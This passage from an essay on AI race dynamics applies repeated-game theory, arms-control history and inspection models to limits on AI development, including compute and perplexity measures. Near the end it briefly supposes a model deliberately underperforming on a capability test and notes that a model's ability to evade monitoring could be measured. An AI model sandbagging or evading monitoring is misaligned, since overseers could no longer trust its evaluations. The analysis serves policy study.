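Rivals could agree that whoever gets ahead must share the gains. If the winner in Gan's example kept three-quarters of the control instead of all of it, T would fall from 3.2 to 2.4, just below C. S would rise from 0.6 to 1.4, which is above R, so the fear of stopping alone would disappear as well. The model by Roussel and colleagues is consistent with this. But the winner has to hand over the share after it has won. A government can force a company to do so, but nobody could force a state with a decisive advantage, so the promise is hardest to believe when the prize is largest.

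The winner would give up less by guaranteeing others access to AI services than by sharing control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since most of its members have forgone nuclear weapons and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. But it is easier to tell a reactor from a bomb than a helpful AI model from a dangerous one. The same model can repair software or attack it, and a customer can use its answers to train a competing model.

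Anthropic objects to anything that helps China close the gap in AI, because companies in a close race would feel more pressure to release models without proper safety measures. The company's interest in staying ahead does not make this wrong. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose capability is publicly known chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of hostility between rivals. If sharing technology halved e from 1 to 0.5 but cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety level would drop from 40% to 20%. Sharing makes a continuing race safer only if it reduces hostility by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. The objection is much weaker if access to the technology persuades the rival to stop racing.

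Better defenses would make a lead less useful without relying on anyone to keep a promise. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, using its model Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A rival with a better model can no longer exploit those bugs. Strengthening the defenses of power grids and hospitals makes a lead less useful, but strengthening those of the leader's own data centers makes it last longer, because theft and sabotage are two of the main ways to end it. The leader also decides who gets its best defensive tools first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

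Armstrong and colleagues favor merging rival teams into joint projects, which would reduce the number of competitors and the enmity between them. In their model, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 67% to 42% when everyone's capability is known. But members would learn each other's methods, and one that left could start its breakout from the project's most advanced work. The members could make leaving less attractive by keeping the model weights and compute where none of them could seize them alone, if they could agree on who should guard them.

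## When repeated dealings make restraint pay

When developers A and B deal with each other repeatedly, one that breaches gains 0.7 once but can lose 1.5 in every later period (with C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1.0). Whether that loss deters a breach depends on how much the developer values later periods and how soon the other responds.

### What a breach costs later

Suppose both developers follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger, under which each holds back until the other breaches, then races forever. A's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future counts for A. A payoff one period ahead is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff two periods ahead is worth δ² times as much, and so on. Impatience lowers δ, as does any chance that the dealings will end before the payoff arrives.

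If A keeps the agreement, it gets C in every period, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaches, it gets T once and R from then on, worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

C/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δR/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the payoffs of A and B, this is 0.7/2.2, or 0.32. A could value the next period only a third as much as the present one and still do better by holding back. The payoff S does not appear in the condition, because a party that trusts its rival to follow grim trigger never expects to hold back alone.

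The threat to answer a breach by racing is credible in one sense, because once both sides expect a race, racing is the best choice for each. But both would gain by calling off the punishment and returning to restraint, and a party that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from committing a breach.

So far the answer has come in the very next period. If a breach goes unanswered for k periods, the party in breach gets T for all of them before it falls back to R, and the condition becomes

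δ^k ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition in continuous time, with a lag that covers both noticing a breach and responding to it. In the monthly case of A and B, they must be much more patient for restraint to hold when the lag is longer.

| Months before the answer | Lowest δ per month | Highest monthly chance that dealings end |
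|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 12 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 24 | 0.95 | 5% |

The last column applies to perfectly patient parties, for whom only the chance that their dealings end lowers δ. Among AI developers or governments, the dealings would end if one side won for good. If a breach goes unanswered for a year, restraint fails once the monthly chance of such a win exceeds about 9%. A 9% monthly chance comes to 68% over a year, so these two developers could keep an agreement even if they thought the contest would probably end before either could respond to a breach. A company that also valued money a month away at 2% less than money now could tolerate a monthly chance of only about 7%.

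The calculation assumes that the contest is equally likely to end with or without a breach, and that both sides then get nothing. It may be more realistic to assume that only a breach can end the contest, and that the winner then keeps its payoff of 3.2 in every later period. Under this assumption, the limit for a perfectly patient party is again 9% a month. But the size of the prize matters as much here as the speed of the technology, since the limit would be less than 3% if winning for good were worth 6.4 per period instead of 3.2.

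Fearon points out that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the party with the worse deal is more tempted to renege. Suppose A and B agree on limits that give A 2.9 and B 2.1. If each expects the other to respond to a breach in the next period, A needs a δ of at least 0.14 to comply, while B needs 0.5. If the response took a year, B would break the agreement once the monthly chance of their dealings ending exceeded about 6%. Limits that preserve an American lead would put China in B's position.

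### The problem of a last round

Repetition can fail completely to sustain restraint if both parties know which round is the last. In that round, neither has any future restraint to lose, so both advance. In the round before it, each knows that both will advance next whatever happens now, so holding back earns nothing and both advance then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first, a process game theorists call unraveling.

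Building superintelligence could be the last round of the rivalry if the first party to do it gained enough power to ignore its rivals afterward. A government that expected this to happen in a particular month would have no reason to hold back in the month before, since nobody could punish it later. The argument depends on a decisive lead, which Katzke and Futerman assume and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

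In practice nobody knows when the last round will come. Fearon attaches little importance to the last-round problem because the effect can vanish if the parties are even slightly unsure of the date. But uncertainty helps only while the end remains unlikely enough. If both sides expect the monthly chance of a decisive win to rise above 9% in two years and stay there, they also expect restraint to fail then. That point acts as a known last round, and the agreement can fail before it arrives. More precise forecasts of AI progress could therefore weaken an agreement if both sides believed them.

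The two sides may also have other dealings that outlast the contest over AI. The United States and China trade with each other, and AI companies share customers, suppliers and regulators. If B can withdraw cooperation worth more than 0.7 to A elsewhere, A has a reason to hold back even in the last round. A party could also deposit something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) discusses such "hostages" as one extension of the basic theory. Both remedies work against a company that gains a temporary lead, but they would not work against a state so far ahead that it could take back its deposit and dictate the terms of trade.

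Another remedy is to divide the stakes. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of research on cooperation, recommends turning a single prisoner's dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end. If A and B split one large decision into ten equal steps, a party that cheats at the first step gains 0.07 and risks losing 0.15 at each of the remaining nine. AI developers could similarly agree to a series of modest limits, each conditional on compliance with the one before, instead of a single long halt. The method works only if cheating is caught before it yields more than one or two steps' worth of gains. A developer that could hide a large training run for a year would collect the gains from many steps at once.

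### Tit for tat and mistaken signals

Grim trigger is useful for deriving a threshold, but few governments would want to race forever because of one violation. A milder rule is tit for tat, under which a party starts by holding back and then copies whatever its rival did last. This requires slightly more patience than grim trigger, because a rival can breach once, accept one round of punishment and return to the agreement. With the payoffs of A and B, such a breach is unprofitable only if δ is at least 0.37.

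Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Each submitted program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, a player got 5 points for advancing alone, 3 if both held back, 1 if both advanced and 0 for holding back alone. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It also won the second, which Axelrod (1980) reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, even though the 62 entrants knew the results of the first and could plan for them.

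*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 runs of the tournament using the restored original programs. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so different random numbers could easily have given Axelrod a different winner.

The tournament's conditions favored cooperation. With those payoffs, cooperating with grim trigger is worthwhile once δ reaches 0.5. Axelrod drew the match lengths as if each move had a 0.35% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ above 0.99. Programs could also respond to a defection on the next move. The tournament is therefore good evidence about which rules do well when play is likely to continue for a long time and breaches are obvious, but poor evidence about a contest that might end within a few years.

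Programs in the original tournament also never misread each other. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat and A wrongly concludes that B has cheated. A advances in response, B then answers A's advance, and they go on taking turns. Each then averages 1.9 per period instead of 2.5. A second mistake can restore mutual restraint or turn the alternation into a full race. Over a long enough time, even very rare mistakes bring the average down to about 1.8. Under grim trigger, one mistake starts a permanent race.

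When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65% and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which behaves much like tit for tat but can break out of a cycle of retaliation, came tenth. In a tournament of 272 programs without errors, it placed 16th, the highest of the original entries, behind mostly programs that researchers had trained by machine learning. Knight and colleagues caution that the test with errors is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had expected mistakes.

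*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses two ways to repair tit for tat. A generous party leaves some apparent breaches unanswered. A contrite party that has breached by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. If A and B are very patient, each could overlook almost two-thirds of apparent breaches before the other would gain by cheating deliberately.

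That room shrinks when responses are already slow. Suppose inspectors need six months to find signs of a forbidden training run, and the injured side waits another six to rule out a misunderstanding. The required monthly δ rises from 0.83 to 0.91, and the highest tolerable chance of a decisive win falls from 17% to 9%. Contrition takes less time, because the party that made the mistake can admit it at once. A developer that discovered it had exceeded a limit could report this and accept a temporary penalty, provided its rivals believed the explanation.

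### What people do in experiments

Programs follow preset rules, so experimenters use human subjects to study how people respond to the prospect of future dealings. They pay subjects to play a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for an unknown number of rounds. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which serves as δ.

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared games that had a set chance of continuing after each round with games of fixed length. According to a later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), cooperation was four times as common with a 75% chance of another round as in games played once. It was also more common than in fixed-length games with the same average number of rounds. However, another experiment, on contributions to a public good, found no difference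 in overall contributions between fixed and uncertain endings. Cooperation typically collapses near a known end, but subjects often cooperate in the early rounds, even though theory predicts that a known end will prevent cooperation from the start.

For their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects played many games in succession, and their behavior changed greatly with experience. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% increases cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in a subject's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth.

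This is discouraging for AI, because the rivals will not get fifteen attempts. They are like subjects in their first game, who responded only weakly to the prospect of future rounds. But governments have advisers and a history of arms control to learn from, and they have far more at stake than a student in a laboratory.

Meeting the threshold for grim trigger also does not guarantee cooperation. By the seventh game, only 49% of subjects cooperated in the opening round when δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when δ was too low.

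One reason is fear. The threshold depends on T, C and R, but a party that is unsure of its rival also has to consider S, its payoff from holding back alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette use a stricter test: would a party cooperate if it thought its rival equally likely to follow grim trigger or to race from the start? The answer is yes if

δ ≥ (T − C + R − S)/(T − S).

For A and B, this raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.42. If a breach goes unanswered for a year, the highest tolerable monthly chance of a decisive win falls from 9% to about 7%. In their seventh game, 56% of subjects cooperated when δ was high enough to pass this test, compared with 16% when it was not.

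Cooperation varies widely even among games that pass the stricter test. In two experiments with an 87.5% chance of another round, cooperation reached 86% when the loss from being exploited was small, but only about a third when the loss was roughly ten times as large. Cooperation is high only when restraint is worthwhile even for a party with considerable doubts about its rival. If δ is 0.35, just above the threshold for grim trigger, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 79% likely to do the same. If δ is 0.5, 33% is enough. An agreement that barely meets the condition is therefore likely to fail, and measures that make exploitation less harmful can help even if they don't reduce the temptation to exploit.

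### Many possible outcomes, and a fight over which

Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient parties can sustain almost any pattern of behavior that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. A and B can each guarantee themselves 1.0 by always advancing. If they are patient enough, they could hold back permanently, hold back every other month, or agree on limits that are much stricter for one of them. They could also race forever, however patient they are, because racing is each side's best response if it expects the other always to race.

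The parties also have to choose among possible agreements, and a long future can delay that choice. In Fearon's model, two states prefer either of two agreements to none but disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, though both are worse off until they settle. Once they settle, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the terms they chose. The longer they expect those terms to last, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones.

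In one of Fearon's examples, the better agreement is worth 20% more than the worse one, and the states discount the future by 10% a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. The same formula gives an average of two years at a discount rate of 5%, and five years at 2%. A two-year delay matters little in tariff negotiations, but the contest over AI might be over by then.

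The result depends partly on the assumption that only two agreements are available. If states can propose any compromise, some bargaining models predict immediate agreement and others still predict long delays. Fearon cites several studies in which governments failed to agree on arms, trade or finance because neither side would accept the other's terms, not because they feared cheating. But he notes a bias in such evidence, since states that expect cheating may never start serious negotiations.

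States negotiating limits on AI would have plenty to disagree about, since a limit on new training would preserve the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capability would let the other side catch up. Fast AI progress could shorten negotiations, because in Fearon's model states settle sooner when they have less time to enjoy an agreement's benefits. But having less time also makes the agreement harder to enforce. States that expect enforcement to fail may still sign vague commitments for political reasons, so hard bargaining over exact limits would be better evidence than quick agreement on a general declaration that states expect enforcement to work.

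## Whether a breach can be seen

The threat to answer a breach deters nobody who expects to escape notice. Suppose A breaches, and B notices with probability q in each period and holds back until it does. A then does better to comply only if

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / [δ(C − R)].

With the payoffs of developers A and B, the chance of detecting a breach, q, must be at least 5% when δ is 0.9 and at least 47% when δ is 0.5. Patient rivals, who have a high δ, can therefore rely on quite poor inspections, as long as no single period decides the contest.

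How likely a rival is to notice a breach depends on what the agreement limits and whether the parties can measure it. Counting data centers, for example, takes different evidence from judging how capable a model is. A party that is complying may still refuse to let inspectors in if the inspection would reveal other things a rival could use. Warships posed few of these problems, because spies could see a hull under construction without entering the shipyard.

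### Why a state that complies may refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a theory of that refusal. An arms race is expensive, so rivals should prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong for less money. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they seldom reach one, because a complying state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

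Their model has an arming state, which could build a new weapon, and a monitoring state, which wants to prevent this. The monitoring state can respond to arming with war, sanctions, sabotage or weapons of its own, all of which are costly. Under a deal, the arming state agrees not to arm, and the monitoring state gives it better terms in their other disputes. The monitoring state withdraws those terms if it catches the arming state cheating.

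Suppose first that there are no inspectors, so the monitoring state depends on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. Let W be what the arming state can expect once it has the weapon, and V what it gets if the deal collapses. Let G be the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming and conflict (S in the original paper). A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

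δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The left side is what the arming state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain, less the cost of trying. The monitoring state can offer the arming state at most G for complying, and can withdraw the offer only if it discovers the cheating, either because the weapon appears or because spies detect the attempt.

Suppose the cost of arming is negligible and the weapon is worth three times the surplus. The monitoring state must then detect 11% of failed attempts if λ is 5%, 22% if λ is 10%, and 50% if λ is 20%. The faster a cheater can succeed, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement.

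Inspections raise the chance of detecting a breach. If inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of a rival's breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by agreeing. This argument applies less well to AI, because a developer that has paused its own work may respond more slowly than one that never stopped.

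In practice, inspectors also learn where the air defenses are, how many shells are in the depot and who guards the president. If this knowledge is valuable enough, the monitoring state gains more by using it to attack or to build up its own forces than by keeping the deal. The arming state foresees this and refuses to allow inspections that reveal so much. Coe and Vaynman call this limit on monitoring the security requirement.

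The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum level of inspection, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If inspectors need a 50% chance of catching an attempt, but any inspections that give them more than a 30% chance would make the arming state unsafe, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides. The minimum is higher for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and the maximum is lower when a state keeps other secrets at the same sites.

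### Iraq and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed inspections. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs and also guarded Saddam. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

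Both superpowers understood the problem early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Most of the agreements that followed covered weapons that each side could count for itself. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to SALT I in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman credit improved spy satellites for the change.

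Satellites could not keep track of intermediate-range missiles, which were small and traveled on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections either. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated these missiles, relied instead on inspections with access to only one production facility. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

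The third setting is the period between the world wars, when Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Together, the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem therefore arose in some of the largest arms races in history, but the 40% figure doesn't measure how much arming it caused, because these races also had other causes.

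### Domestic politics and other explanations

Earlier scholars knew that states worried about spying but considered domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult because of the inspection problem. Hawks in one country demand inspections strict enough to deter cheating, and the other country cannot safely accept them.

Their own account of the INF Treaty gives domestic politics a larger role. Soviet political leaders dropped their opposition to inspections after deciding that their military was using secrecy to cover up waste and incompetence. The new inspection procedures mattered, but so did a change in whose advice the leaders believed.

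Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war. But the American government wanted Saddam gone, so it might have found another reason to invade.

A state that prefers to race can also use the risk of spying as an excuse to refuse inspectors. But much of the evidence here comes from private recordings and internal documents, in which leaders had less reason to pretend. It suggests that fear of inspectors has sometimes been sincere and sometimes decisive. If the United States and China ever negotiate over AI, a refusal to admit inspectors will therefore be weak evidence of secret training.

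### Technology with civilian uses

Most weapons resemble some civilian technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of 24 military technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

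| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". AI seems to belong there because the same model can have peaceful and military uses, and one data center may serve hospitals, banks and an army at once.

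Rivals could limit AI development for every purpose, so that no one has to tell good uses from bad. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to tell army trucks from civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. With a cap on every large training run, inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for, but the cap would also hold back models meant for medicine or commerce.

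### What outsiders can see of AI development

AI developers need buildings, electricity and chips, which are easier to observe than the models themselves. The table lists what each kind of evidence can show.

| Quantity | Visible from outside | Visible to inspectors | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center power | Buildings, substations, cooling equipment | Meter readings | What the computers are doing |
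| Chip counts | Some sales and shipping records | Serial numbers, inventories | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Training compute | Rough estimates from power and chips | Records of each training run | Runs disguised as other work |
| Research staff | Job advertisements, publications | Interviews, team assignments | Research done by AI |
| Algorithms | Published papers, released models | Code, records of experiments | Ideas that nobody has written down |

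Satellites can find a large data center and help analysts estimate how much power it uses. But the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so a power estimate gives only an upper limit on training. Chip counts have the same weakness, and they also depend on finding every site.

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is closer to what an agreement would want to limit. Checking it from a distance works best when dangerous models need enormous training runs, but many may not need them. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer.

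Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. The chips, the rest of their servers and the cooling would draw about 45 megawatts. A run a tenth as large would need only 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and an operator could easily hide it among a big data center's other work. Newer chips would reduce both numbers further.

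backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Some of those proposals assume that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's claim covers only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones may well have taken more compute. That would leave a compute limit useful against the leading models, but less so against models a little way behind them.

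Better algorithms make compute an even less reliable guide, because they let a developer get more from the same chips. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute. After pretraining, developers train a model further, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. A limit on total compute would not stop a developer from moving compute to the more productive method.

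Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around larger pretraining runs were becoming less effective as companies turned to other methods. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which has not happened. But the warning does not depend on that, since further training can add a great deal to a model's abilities even while pretraining improves.

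Algorithms are the hardest of the five to monitor. A new method may take only a few lines of code, and researchers can carry it in their heads to another company. Inspectors who read the code would learn what a rival most wants to know. If an agreement limited training but not research, each side could also store up better methods during a pause, and a party that then broke the agreement could advance faster than before.

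Counting research staff was never a precise measure, and it is less informative now that AI does some of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. An inspector would learn more from these figures than from a list of employees, but the figures come from internal records that outsiders cannot see.

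Companies can also keep finished models to themselves. A chart of model progress that Anthropic published on December 4, 2026 included three unreleased internal models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They dated from August, September and November, and the last was considerably more capable than the company's best public model. Outsiders who judged Anthropic by its releases would have been months out of date. An agreement that takes effect only when a company releases a model would not cover such models, even though the company can use them to speed up its own research.

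### Inspections that reveal less

The sensor used under the INF Treaty let inspectors check one fact while protecting other secrets. Engineers would like to build similar devices for AI, which would show whether a training run exceeds a limit without revealing the model's weights or the company's methods. For example, a device on a data center's cables could record a sample of the traffic between chips. Inspectors could then repeat part of the calculation on chips they trust, inside a secure facility, to check that it matches the run the developer declared.

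*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programs. A cheater would have to defeat all six. If each had an even chance of catching a breach and they were truly independent, a cheater would succeed less than 2% of the time. But a government that controls both the data centers and their staff might defeat several at once, which would make an undetected breach much more likely.

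Some of the tools for detecting a breach exist. Satellites can watch construction sites, and some chips can prove their identity and certify their built-in software to a distant user. But companies designed these chip features for ordinary customers. An agreement between states would need equipment that still worked when the building's owner, with a government's resources, was trying to falsify its readings. Baker and colleagues found that many of the necessary technologies had not yet been built or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, but an employee who reports a secret project takes a far greater risk in an authoritarian state than in a democracy.

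Coe and Vaynman suggest a trusted third party that would see everything but report only whether a state was complying. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a small trial of this idea. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on redacted evidence.

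A third party can therefore inspect a frontier developer and keep its secrets. But a rival would have to trust METR's conclusions without being able to examine the best evidence for them, and METR itself found much of that evidence open to several interpretations. Anthropic also invited the evaluators in, whereas an inspector checking for a breach must be able to look at things the company would prefer not to have inspected.

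Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access like that of its own risk assessment teams. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants legislation to include evaluators with "employee-like access". This could work among American companies, which might come to trust the same evaluators. It would be much harder to find people whom both the American and Chinese governments trusted, and the CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq gives any government a reason to be suspicious.

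Coe and Vaynman argue that open societies are easier to monitor without inspections, and that this led the United States to favor inspections during the Cold War and the Soviet Union to resist them. The United States may again have more to gain from inspections, because China can learn a good deal about American data centers from planning applications, company accounts and news reports without sending anyone.

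### The dispute over perplexity

Developers could limit how capable a model becomes instead of how much compute goes into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69.

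Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He proposed that developers agree not to cross limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for similar limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

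Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects both better algorithms and more compute, so a developer could not get around a perplexity limit just by using its chips more efficiently in pretraining.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but identified three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. The most basic is that loss measures only pretraining and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech) reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on the index of overall capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than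 o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening their models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) helps explain how. It shows mathematically that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. For example, a model might choose between two options, be right 90% of the time and give its choice a probability of 90%. Its log-perplexity would be 0.33. If its developer lowered the stated probability to 70%, its log-perplexity would rise to 0.44, although the model would make the same choices. An inspector with access to the model could detect and reverse such a crude adjustment, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

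The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A narrower problem is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, with a −log of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.69, while one that splits it into 1,800 has 0.50. The second would look far closer to a limit, or past it, without being any better. Measuring per character would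 remove this difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was easy.

Commenters disagreed about how serious a problem gaming is. Zach Stein-Perlman thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing useful abilities, and preferred caps on compute. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most other measures, unless a developer was willing to sabotage its own results. They agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough.

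Kaplan's criticisms are strong against perplexity as the only limit but weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which allows for other measurements. Kaplan suggests also measuring a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each would catch something perplexity misses, but developers could game these too. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on a capability test, and a company might understate how much of its research AI performs.

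All these measures require access to the developer's models or records. OpenAI's published figures come from text in its private codebase, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Sharing results also lets rivals see how far each company has progressed. Pachocki acknowledged this drawback but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that if developers keep racing, knowing each other's progress could make them take more risks.

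Inspectors would also have to measure often. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would take 11 months to cross the range from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but only about seven weeks at the later one. An inspector who came every three months could then find a model above the range on one visit and its successor below it on the next.

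## Whether a breach can be answered in time

A government has to get evidence of a breach and act on it before its rival pulls decisively ahead, because after that it can do nothing useful with the evidence.

In nuclear negotiations, a state's breakout time is how long it would need to make enough material for one bomb if it stopped observing its limits. The United States wanted the 2015 nuclear agreement to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. For AI, the equivalent is how long a country that broke an agreed pause would need to gain a lead its rival could not undo.

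Gan cites a 1989 US government paper on verifying START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States was then negotiating with the Soviet Union. The paper separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having a countermeasure ready in time. Each task takes time. Suppose inspectors notice after two months that a data center is drawing more power than its owner declared. Analysts take three more months to establish that the owner is training a frontier model, and the other side takes another three to restart its own program. If the owner needs only seven months to get decisively ahead, the response comes a month too late, even though the inspectors did their job well.

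### How long a lead lasts after the leader stops

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower both pause, and the follower may then advance in secret. The follower starts six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share d of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

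(1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a) months.

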